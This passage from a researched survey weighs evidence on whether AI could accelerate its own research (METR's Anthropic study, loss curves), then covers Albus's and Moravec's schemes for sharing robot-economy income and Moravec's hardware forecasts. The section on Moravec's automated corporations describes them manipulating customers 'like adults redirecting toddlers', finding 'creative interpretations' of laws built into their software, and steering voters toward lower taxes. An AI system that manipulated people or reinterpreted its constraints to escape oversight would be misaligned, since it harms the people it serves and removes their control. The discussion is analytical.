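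Tadepalli compares published estimates of the ratio:

| What researchers measured | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, by a different team | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | None given | 1–4 |
| AI's efficiency at fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

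Tadepalli's own estimate comes from AI models that became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. His model's second requirement is that AI take over new research tasks quickly enough. He assesses this using the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that people still had to do. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

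Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. AI met both requirements in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too poor to support one. Most of the disagreement comes from how fast AI becomes more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

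Estimates of this input vary even more across other sources. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. Dividing these by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would give ratios from about 0.5 to 2.7. The ratios would also change if some of the progress came from the growing supply of computers for experiments.

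Cunningham and colleagues approach the threshold differently, measuring AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them. This is below the threshold, but the gain has been increasing.

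They also describe how AI could cross the threshold only for a while. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, and some algorithms have little room left for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress would then accelerate until the algorithms that AI can't improve took up most of the cost, and then slow down again.

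### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026 METR published a study of the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

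Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a doubling of speed does not show that the acceleration will compound. If λ + φ is below 1, handing research to AI can still greatly speed up progress before ideas become too hard to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, looks at each step of the feedback separately and concludes that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought, and that a given amount of research brings somewhat more progress. The growth of computing for training did not speed up. This counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps without more computers, but not against the view that computing will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson now thinks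 an explosion more likely, but says "it could still go either way".

Others doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more computers for their experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress depends on labour and computing with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, as in the earlier example. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Allowing for the extra computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. However, Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives, which weakens the argument.

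The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did so in late 2025, perhaps because of the same one-time change. This fits with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A one-time change in training methods would be little evidence about whether AI can keep accelerating its own improvement.

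A company first trains a language model to predict text and only later teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well the company's models predict text after the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate this measure, called the loss. It is the average, over each word or word fragment in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. A lower loss means better predictions.

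Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and is now rising by about 17% a year.

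This is a striking change in the rate of progress, but the threshold depends on progress relative to research effort. Raschka would like to see the same chart with the computing used to train each model. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can separate better methods from larger training runs. The commenter gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks the break has an ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. If gw is right, the recent rate will not last.

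The measure also has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the code sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into fragments, which may affect the comparison. The loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

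Anthropic followed with its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also cautioned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. To estimate the returns to research, economists would need to know how much human and AI labour went into each improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of staff numbers and computing for experiments, but no public data on how much computing the companies use to run AI researchers.

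## Albus and Moravec on an economy run by robot companies

The equations for self-improving machines describe how fast the machines might improve, but not who would receive the income the machines produce. James Albus, who developed robot control systems at the National Bureau of Standards, an American government laboratory, had been working on that question since the mid-1970s. Albus (1975), *The Economics of the Robot Revolution*, presented his ideas in Analog, a science fiction magazine, and in 1976 he expanded them into a book, *Peoples' Capitalism*. *Analog April 1975*, a reader's blog post about that issue, reports that Albus wanted governments to provide a standard income from wealth that citizens owned in common, but did not seem hopeful that anyone would adopt the idea.

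Hans Moravec took up the plan in the 1990s, when he described an economy in which robot companies do all the essential work. Leontief and Nilsson had also worried about how people would get an income in such an economy, but Albus and Moravec did more to work out the institutions that might provide it.

### Plenty of work, but whose income?

Albus explained his reasoning in a background paper for the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), a report to Congress. "There is not a fixed amount of work!" he wrote, arguing that people could always find more to do in fighting poverty and disease, cleaning up the environment or exploring space, as long as there was a way to pay them. He thought demand was just as easy to create, and took inflation as evidence that consumers already wanted more than industry could supply. That evidence is weak,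 because expensive energy can also push up prices, and Albus blamed the energy crisis for some of the unemployment among car workers.

He expected building robots to provide many jobs at first. An installed robot cost $30,000 to $80,000, which he equated with two to four person-years of work, and the robot market was growing by 35% a year. As long as that growth continued, he wrote, robot production would add jobs about as fast as robots took them away. If 100 robots each do one person's job, 35% growth means companies build 35 more over the next year. At four person-years each, this employs 140 people, while the robots now do 135 people's jobs, so the claim just about holds. At two person-years each, it employs only 70. If growth slows to 10%, building robots employs only 40 people even at four person-years each, while the robots do 110 people's jobs.

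Albus expected that automatic factories would eventually make the parts for other automatic factories, and that building robots would then need few people. He recommended retraining, a working week that could shrink to 30, 20 or even 10 hours, and much wider ownership of the machines. If everyone owned "the equivalent of one or two robots", he wrote, everyone would be financially independent.

The number is about right for robots that each do one person's job, since such a robot earns about one person's wage. In the farming country with 300 robots, the wage fell from 5 tonnes to 2.5, and each robot also earned 2.5. A worker who owned one robot would again receive 5 tonnes, and one who owned two would receive 7.5.

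But Albus also thought the cost of robots might fall as fast as the cost of computing, which he estimated was falling by 20% a year. Competition would then reduce what each robot earned. If an $80,000 robot returns 10%, it earns $8,000 a year. Ten years later, the same robot would cost about $8,600 and earn about $860 a year. That might still buy as many manufactured goods as before, because robots would have made those cheaper too, but it would buy much less land or energy. To be secure, people would need a share of the whole economy, including its land and energy, not just a fixed number of robots.

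### How the public would buy the machines

Most people can't save enough from their wages to live on dividends. In *The New Capitalists*, Kelso and Adler (1961) had already proposed freeing growth "from the Slavery of Savings", as their subtitle put it. Albus had a similar aim. In his autobiographical essay *A Computational Theory of Mind*, he summarised Peoples' Capitalism as a plan to raise public money, invest it in profitable businesses and pay everybody an equal dividend.

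In *Path to a Better World*, Albus (2011) set out a later version in which citizens would invest individually. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, would issue credit to local banks, which would lend it to citizens to invest in approved funds. The funds would finance new plants and machinery, and their profits would repay the loans and provide dividends.

Suppose a citizen borrows $10,000 at 4% interest and the fund earns 10%. If all of the $1,000 yearly profit goes towards the loan, the citizen repays it in about 13 years and receives $1,000 a year from then on. An income of $20,000 a year would require borrowing $200,000. The plan depends on the gap between the two rates. If the fund earned only 4%, the profits would cover only the interest, and if it earned less, somebody would have to make up the loss.

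Credit alone doesn't produce steel or workers to build the new plants. Suppose a country is already producing all it can, $1,000 million a year, of which people consume $800 million and businesses invest $200 million. If the new loans pay for another $100 million of investment, total spending rises to $1,100 million but output doesn't increase, so prices rise. Albus therefore added a compulsory savings programme. It would deduct money from people's pay, with larger deductions for high earners and monthly adjustments for inflation, and give them five-year bonds in return. If this reduced consumption by $100 million, total spending would return to $1,000 million, including $300 million of investment.

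Albus's plan still makes people save according to their pay, but it also gives shares to people who could never have saved enough to buy them. In the future he was preparing for, most income would come from dividends. Deductions from pay could then no longer restrain spending, and the government would have to make people save some of their dividends as well.

The labour economist Richard Freeman later made a similar case for wider ownership. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published in IZA World of Labor, he noted that earlier fears that machines would cause mass unemployment had proved false when the economy recovered. In *Ownership When AI Robots Do More of the Work*, he reviewed ways to give employees shares in their own firms and part of the profits, but concluded that citizens would also need a stake in business as a whole, through pension funds, mutual funds and government-owned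 funds. Employee ownership alone cannot spread the profits of a fully automated company, because it has no employees.

### Moravec's missing customers

Moravec (1993) came to the same question by asking who would buy what the robots made. In *The Age of Robots*, he expected capable, inexpensive robots to take over food production, manufacturing and other primary industries, leaving nearly everyone else to make a living by amusing other people. Service workers can buy food and manufactured goods today because the people who produce them spend some of their pay on services. As robots replaced those producers, money would still flow into the primary industries, but less and less would flow back, because robots don't buy services. Prices would fall, and in what Moravec called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

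He then pointed out that the scenario left out the companies' shareholders, who would go on collecting dividends after the last worker had gone and could spend them on services. Moravec compared the result to feudal society, with robots as the serfs, shareholders as the lords, and most people as the townspeople who lived by selling services to the lords and to each other.

A hypothetical economy of 100 people illustrates the argument. Together they spend $2,000 a week, half on goods and half on services. Forty work in the goods industry, 50 provide services, and ten own the goods companies. The companies take in $1,000, pay $800 in wages and distribute $200 as dividends. Everyone has an income of $20 a week.

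Now robots replace the 40 goods workers, who start providing services instead. The goods companies still take in $1,000, but all of it goes to the ten owners, who receive $100 each. The 90 service workers together earn $1,000. Both groups spend half their income on goods and half on services, so the goods companies again sell $1,000 worth and the service workers again earn $1,000. Total income is unchanged, but each service worker now earns only $11.11.

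What the owners buy also matters. If they spend half their income on new machines, that money goes to companies they own and comes back to them as dividends without going to anyone else. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that total spending stays at $2,000 a week.

| | Income of each owner | Income of each service worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | $20 | $20 |
| Owners consume everything they receive | $100 | $11.11 |
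| Owners spend half on new machines | $133 | $7.41 |
| Owners spend 90% on new machines | $182 | $2.02 |

Moravec was therefore right that the flow of money back to ordinary people could shrink almost to nothing. This could happen even if no money piled up unspent, as long as owners preferred more robots to more concerts. If all 100 people owned equal shares and provided services, and nobody bought new machines, each would receive $10 in dividends and $10 from services, and everyone would be back at $20.

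People can earn less money without becoming poorer if prices fall enough. In the second row, 90 people provide services instead of 50, which makes services cheaper, so each service worker can buy as many services as before. But each can afford 44% fewer goods unless the robots produce more. If robots raise the output of goods by 80%, prices fall enough for service workers to buy as many goods as before. If output rises further, they gain even without a share in the companies. In the last row, goods would have to fall to about a tenth of their old price for service workers to buy as many as before.

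This country would have at least as many goods as before and far more people providing services, so it could always compensate the losers. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz discuss the conditions under which AI could bring one about. They also use simple economic models to show how policy can counter AI's effects on inequality, even if machines come to dominate human labour.

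### When the owners do not spend

Money does stop flowing if the owners keep it as cash. Suppose 20 companies in the small economy each employ two of the 40 goods workers. Whatever the owners earn, they still spend the same $200 a week as at the start. Prices stay the same for now.

If one company replaces its two workers, it saves $40 a week in wages. The dismissed workers and the service workers they used to pay then buy less, which eventually costs the goods industry $40 a week in sales. The company bears only a twentieth of this loss, or $2, so it gains $38. Each of the other companies has the same incentive. But if all 20 replace their workers, each saves $40 in wages and loses $40 in sales. Total profits are then $200, the same as at the start, while the service workers' total income has fallen from $1,000 to $200.

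No company could avoid this by keeping its workers, because it would pay the extra $40 in wages and still lose most of its sales. This makes the risk of a collapse in demand more serious than Albus thought in 1982, when he assumed that purchasing power could always grow with output. By 2011 he had come to expect that, under the present system, growth would slow as jobs disappeared and consumers spent less.

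The shortage of demand need not last. As prices fall, the owners' idle cash buys more, so they may decide to spend it, and the government can borrow it or give people money to spend. Companies would also stop making goods they couldn't sell long before their warehouses were full. But if the owners start consuming everything they receive, the service workers only get back to $11.11, and the same people still own the shares.

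### Retirement from birth

Moravec doubted that a majority with the vote would put up with a class of idle hereditary capitalists. He mentioned Albus's plan to give all citizens stock in trusts that owned automated industries. He dated the plan to the early 1980s, which is several years too late. He also pointed out that the American public already owned most of the country's capital indirectly, through pension funds.

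That ownership may not survive automation. People build up pensions from their wages, and a person who saves a tenth of a $20 weekly wage puts aside $2, but only about $1.10 once the wage falls to $11. Retired people have to sell shares to cover their living expenses. If younger workers can't afford those shares, the buyers will be people who already own a lot. Moravec had said that owners stay owners unless they sell out, but pensioners sell some of their shares every year.

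Moravec's own proposal avoided this by taxing robot industries. The government would pay the money out as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He saw an opportunity in America's social security system, which was going to need money from general taxation anyway because there would be too few workers to support the large generation born after the Second World War. In a 1995 Wired interview recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, he called the result "lifetime social-security payments". He thought "pension" was the right word because he was describing the retirement of the whole human race.

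Lowering the retirement age step by step has the practical advantage that total pension spending can rise with the robot companies' profits. In a hypothetical country of 80 people, one of each age from 0 to 79, the companies make $500 a week in profit and each pensioner receives $10 a week. Retirement at 65 would cost $150 a week, or 30% of profits, and retirement at 40 would cost $400, or 80%. Retirement from birth would cost $800, so the country could not afford it until the companies earned more.

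High taxes would also slow that growth. In the earlier example of robot factories in space, each robot produced output worth half its cost each year, and 10% of the robots wore out annually. If a tax takes half of the output and the companies reinvest the rest, the number of robots grows by 15% a year. If the tax takes 80%, the companies can only replace the robots that wear out. If voters chose high taxes to get large pensions soon, their later pensions would therefore be smaller.

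In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair asked about the complaint that labour-saving technologies never bring the better life they promise. Moravec disagreed with the complaint, but he thought that sharing out the work, as unions had done, was no longer enough. Despite his "free-market reflexes", he thought redistribution was the only answer. He saw no point in giving people strong incentives to work harder when even their best work could not match a machine's.

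### Companies that can move away

Moravec expected small communities, which he called tribes, to collect the taxes and share them out. Companies would operate worldwide and could leave a tribe that taxed them too heavily. He thought the tribes would learn "modesty of expectation" from this, much as earlier peoples had learned not to exhaust their land.

Competition between communities might push taxes much lower than he had in mind. Suppose ten communities each host companies that together earn $100 a week, and each community takes 80% of it. If one cuts its rate to 70% and all the companies move there, its revenue jumps from $80 to $700. The others have to match the lower rate to get their companies back, and then each community collects $70. Any of them can now gain by cutting its rate to 60%. With no agreement to stop them, the cuts continue until the tax barely exceeds what it costs to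 host the companies.

Today a company may put up with a high tax because it needs skilled workers, roads and customers nearby. Moravec noted that robot companies would not need a trained population. He thought this would help poor countries, which could attract industry by offering sites and raw materials at a lower tax. But companies' freedom to move to countries with lower taxes would also make it harder for any country to pay generous pensions.

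His main examples of life without work were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money paid for foreign labour and gave citizens free education, health care and undemanding jobs. These countries could support their citizens because oil can't move somewhere with lower taxes, whereas a robot factory could move unless it needed a particular mine or a sunny piece of desert. Communities would therefore do better to tax land and natural resources, or to tax sales where the customers live, because a company can't escape a sales tax by moving its factory.

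International agreement is another possibility. Moravec told Blair that bodies like the United Nations or the World Bank might protect countries that couldn't protect themselves, and that a robot company settling in a country should have to pay taxes to the local population. He did not explain how to stop a country from offering companies better terms.

### Choosy customers and human voters

Moravec thought taxes would be a robot company's biggest expense and that most of its income would come from "choosy human customers". These are connected because companies need money to pay tax, and if the government gives its tax revenue to people, companies have to earn it back by selling people things they want. In the small economy where 90% of dividends go into new machines, robot companies mostly serve each other. If the government taxed those dividends heavily and people spent the proceeds, far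 more of what the companies made would be for people.

Moravec expected ordinary manufactured goods to become too cheap to be very profitable. Companies would have to compete by inventing new products, such as robot playmates, personalised works of art and new medical treatments, and companies that attracted too few customers would fail. He developed the idea in his later book, *Robot*. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the book, describes fully automated corporations that compete for market share, mine asteroids, redesign themselves and belong to people "only nominally".

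Competition of this kind would push companies to sell things, which does not always make customers better off. Moravec realised this and expected companies to develop detailed models of human psychology and manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Customers this easy to manipulate have less control over companies than their spending suggests. A rival might offer to protect them from manipulation, but it would also have to persuade them to buy.

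The other human advantage was the vote, which Moravec saw no reason to give to robots. He wrote that the main job of voters in the twenty-first century would be to protect their retirement benefits. The government could fine or dissolve a company that broke the law, or pay other companies to use force against it. He also wanted to build the law into the companies' software, so that they would have no desire to cheat. Built-in rules would make lawful companies act together against outlaws, and antitrust rules would split up companies that grew too large. People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful robots would have to give up their vote and pension and leave the Earth, with a severance payment to help them settle in space.

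These safeguards depend on each other. Voters can set a high tax, but they collect it only if the companies obey or other companies force them to. The vote works if the companies are already built to obey. Otherwise, voters who are as easy to steer as toddlers might choose whatever tax the companies preferred. Splitting up large companies would make it harder for one to take control, but it would not stop several from realizing that they would all gain from lower taxes.

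Economists who model a tax normally assume that companies pay it. They can then calculate how large a tax would compensate the losers, or how much it would reduce growth. Moravec's voters would also need a way to keep their instructions in force while companies far more capable than they are go on redesigning their own software. Moravec expected the built-in laws to need a period of adjustment, because companies would sometimes find "creative interpretations" of them. He did not explain how people would recognise such an interpretation, or correct it if the company's other products had already persuaded them that nothing was wrong.

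## Moravec's dates for human-level computers and robots

People would need Moravec's pensions only once robots could do most jobs for less than a person's wage. From the 1970s on, he published predictions of when this would happen. He estimated how much computing a human brain does, then worked out how soon that much would be cheap.

### When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker

Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and a robot could do the same job. The robot's body costs $30,000, the price Binder used, and power and repairs cost $5,000 a year. The body and the computer last five years, so the owner loses a fifth of their price each year, and also wants a 5% return on the money. If C is the price of a computer that can do what the worker's brain does, then

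yearly cost of the robot = 0.25 × ($30,000 + C) + $5,000

This equals the wage when C is $110,000. A desk job needs no body, so the machine costs only 0.25 × C, excluding electricity.

| Price of the computer | Yearly cost of a robot | Yearly cost of a desk machine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $262,500 | $250,000 |
| $110,000 | $40,000 | $27,500 |
| $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
| $1,000 | $12,750 | $250 |

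As computing gets cheaper, the body goes from a small share of the robot's cost to nearly all of it. Better chips then do little more to lower the robot's cost, while the cost of the desk machine keeps falling. The break-even date also depends on the wage. For a job that pays $200,000, the robot breaks even when the computer still costs $750,000.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set a much stricter condition, that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Like Bowden, he saw no point in using a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. But an employer who pays a worker $40,000 a year would not wait for the price of a brain to fall to $1,000. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a brain would cost $110,000 about ten years before it cost $1,000.

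### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started from the retina because biologists understood its wiring well and because he had spent years writing robot vision programs that did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 points × 10 times a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

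In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated that matching the human retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

The multiplier is much less certain than the figure for the retina. In *The Universal Robot* (1991) and again in 1993, Moravec gave the same billion operations a second for the retina but only ten trillion, or 10 million MIPS, for the brain, a multiplier of 10,000. The 1998 paper does not explain why its multiplier is ten times larger. It describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which shows only that the multiplier is at least about 30,000. In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, Moravec instead divided the weight of a 1,500-gram brain by the 0.02 grams of the retina that process images. This gave a multiplier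 of 75,000, and he rounded the resulting estimate for the brain up to 100 million MIPS. All these estimates assume that the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram as the retina.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. The figures agree if Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency. If it was one thousandth, the same match implies a brain of 3 billion MIPS.

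The estimate also covers only programs that imitate what large groups of neurons do together. A computer running at 100 million MIPS could spend 1,000 instructions a second on each of 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His dates therefore apply to robots but not to uploads, which would have to copy a brain in more detail.

### How the dates moved

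Moravec's 1978 essay compared the human brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He calculated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations on a whole image every second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, making it 1.6 million times slower. He also calculated that if the brain's 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain processes 40 trillion bits a second, compared with 8.5 million for the PDP-10.

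Moravec described both gaps as about a millionfold, but the two estimates agree less closely than that. The first covers only vision, and he then cut it tenfold because a program could skip some of the operations. The second is nearly five millionfold, and would be about twelve millionfold with the 100 billion neurons he mentioned elsewhere in the essay.

Moravec believed that $1,000 would buy a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and a tenfold fall over the five after that. Human-equivalent hardware would then cost $1 million in about 1988. He expected it to reach the price of a pocket calculator 15 years later. At the usual rate, 15 years would bring $1 million down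 only to $1,000, and a simple calculator already cost $5 in 1976. He was therefore counting on cheap robot labour and better engineering to make prices fall faster.

According to Moravec's later figures, the PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, and 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990. A million MIPS therefore cost about $1 billion two years after he had expected it to cost $1 million. He must have overestimated what $1,000 could buy in 1978, because otherwise the price of computing would hardly have fallen over the next twelve years.

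| Written | Computing needed to match a brain | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 1 million MIPS | 1988 for $1 million, about 2003 at calculator prices |
| 1991 and 1993 | 10 million MIPS | Hardware in under 50 years, humanlike robots in 2030–2040 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | Cheap machines in the 2020s |
| 1999 | 100 million MIPS | Humanlike robots by 2040 |

Between 1978 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for human-level machines rose a hundredfold. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, that increase accounts for ten years of delay. His date for cheap machines slipped by about 20 years, and the rest of the delay came from his mistakes about prices.

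From 1991 Moravec also divided the future of robots into four generations, each with the abilities of a more advanced animal than the last. The table shows the dates and computing power from his 1993 article, with the revised computing power from 1999.

| Generation | Expected | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Finds its way around and does programmed chores |
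| Mammal | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learns from success and failure |
| Primate | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Rehearses a task in simulation before doing it |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 3 million | 100 million | Reasons |

In the 1993 version, the human-class robot has 3 million MIPS, less than a third of the 10 million that the same article says a brain needs. The earlier generations improve about thirtyfold each time, so 3 million may be a slip for 30 million. The 1999 article also contradicts itself. It reports that computing power for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s, but says that a millionfold gap will take 30 or 40 years to close "at the present pace". Yearly doubling would close it in 20. The article's subtitle gives 2050 as the date when robots start to rival people, while the text gives 2040.

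### The forecasts in 2026

Moravec's 1998 forecast for processing speed came true. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, though many shops charged more. It can do about 105 trillion calculations a second, slightly more than his estimate for the brain. In 1999 he mentioned a $1,600 laptop with 500 MIPS. From that laptop to the RTX 5090, the price of computing halved about every 18 months for 25 years. This is slower than the yearly halving he saw in the late 1990s but the same as the rate he gave for the 1980s. The card reaches its top speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once, so the comparison overstates its speed on other tasks, but much of the work in vision and AI is of that kind.

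The forecast did much worse on memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which comes to 100 million megabytes. The graphics card has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 as much. At $3 a gigabyte, the full amount would cost $300,000, well above the $110,000 at which the robot in the earlier example breaks even. But a robot may need far less, since language models that fit into about a terabyte, a hundredth of Moravec's figure, hold more facts than any person knows.

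Moravec's best forecast about robots, made in 1999, was that the first mass-market ones would be small vacuum cleaners that learned their way around a home and returned to a dock to recharge. Manufacturers sold close to 20 million consumer robots in 2024, mostly for domestic tasks such as cleaning floors, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *service robots see global growth boom*. Mobile robots for industry have also multiplied, though later than he expected. He counted only about 10,000 at work in 1999. Companies bought 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025 alone, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

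The forecast that person-sized robots would be able to do almost any simple chore by 2010 failed, and such robots are still not on general sale 16 years later. IFR puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) at about 7,000 in 2025, and says most still do specialised work and often need a remote human operator.

Humanoid sales are growing very fast, but nobody knows exactly how fast. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and one of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a higher figure than any of these, from a Chinese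 industry body.

Where the robots go matters more for wages than the exact number. Counterpoint, the research firm behind the 22,000 estimate, found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, as reported in 杨's *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026). Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, or about 4,000 robots. Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Counterpoint's count for the third quarter was above 16,000, and DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes most of the growth to shops, theme parks and other public places.

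Remote operation can cancel the saving from a cheap computer. In the earlier example, a robot with a $1,000 computer costs $12,750 a year. If it needs its own operator, paid $40,000 a year, the total rises to $52,750, and hiring the worker is cheaper. If one operator can look after four robots, each robot costs $22,750 a year, which is less than the worker costs.

Reliability is another obstacle. Moravec reported that customers in the 1990s wanted at least six months without trouble, and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. A robot can therefore give an impressive demonstration years before it is reliable enough to be worth buying.

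Moravec's main assumption was that machines' abilities would grow with the computing power available to their designers. This has not held for robots. A home computer now has the processing speed he assigned to his human-class robot, but robots on the market struggle with chores he expected them to do at a twenty-thousandth of that speed. In 1999 he wrote that it would count against his view if robots still lacked specific skills after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. Household work currently looks like such a skill, unless his estimate for the brain was much too low. Robots may also learn it with better training, so their current difficulty is not good evidence that brains can do something computers cannot.

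### Reasoning before housework

In Moravec's four generations of robots, housework comes first and reasoning last. But AI now proves major theorems and writes much of the world's new software, while robots that can tidy an ordinary kitchen remain rare. Moravec himself had argued for years that reasoning is easier for machines than perceiving and moving. He explained that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps a hundred thousand, so people are much better at picking up a cup than at mathematics, even though they think the opposite.

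In 1991 Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement. On those figures, computers that matched people at perception would have a million times the power needed to match them at proving theorems. In 1998 he compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape. Chess and theorem proving were foothills that the water had already reached, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction were among the highest peaks.

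The two orders conflict less than they seem to, because the generations describe the abilities of robots rather than of AI in general. In 1993 Moravec expected a separate AI industry to make reasoning programs "quite superhuman" while robots were still learning to see and move. He put reasoning last for robots because existing reasoning programs needed people to prepare small amounts of tidy information for them. The programs had no common sense, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. He thought robots would first have to build detailed simulations of the physical world, which a reasoning program could then consult.

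Moravec was wrong about where machines would get their common sense. Language models acquired much of it from text, without a robot to collect it. People had written a great deal about bicycles and antibiotics, but nobody had recorded the forces in their fingers each time they picked up a cup. So general reasoning arrived ahead of his schedule and household robots fell behind it. This outcome fits his observation about evolution better than his timetable did.

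This order matters for wages because machines compete first for desk jobs, which also don't require a body. Robin Hanson similarly remarked that janitors' jobs would outlast programmers'. Moravec's dates for cheap hardware do not establish when either group will face competition, because the necessary software came at very different times.

### Estimates based on training

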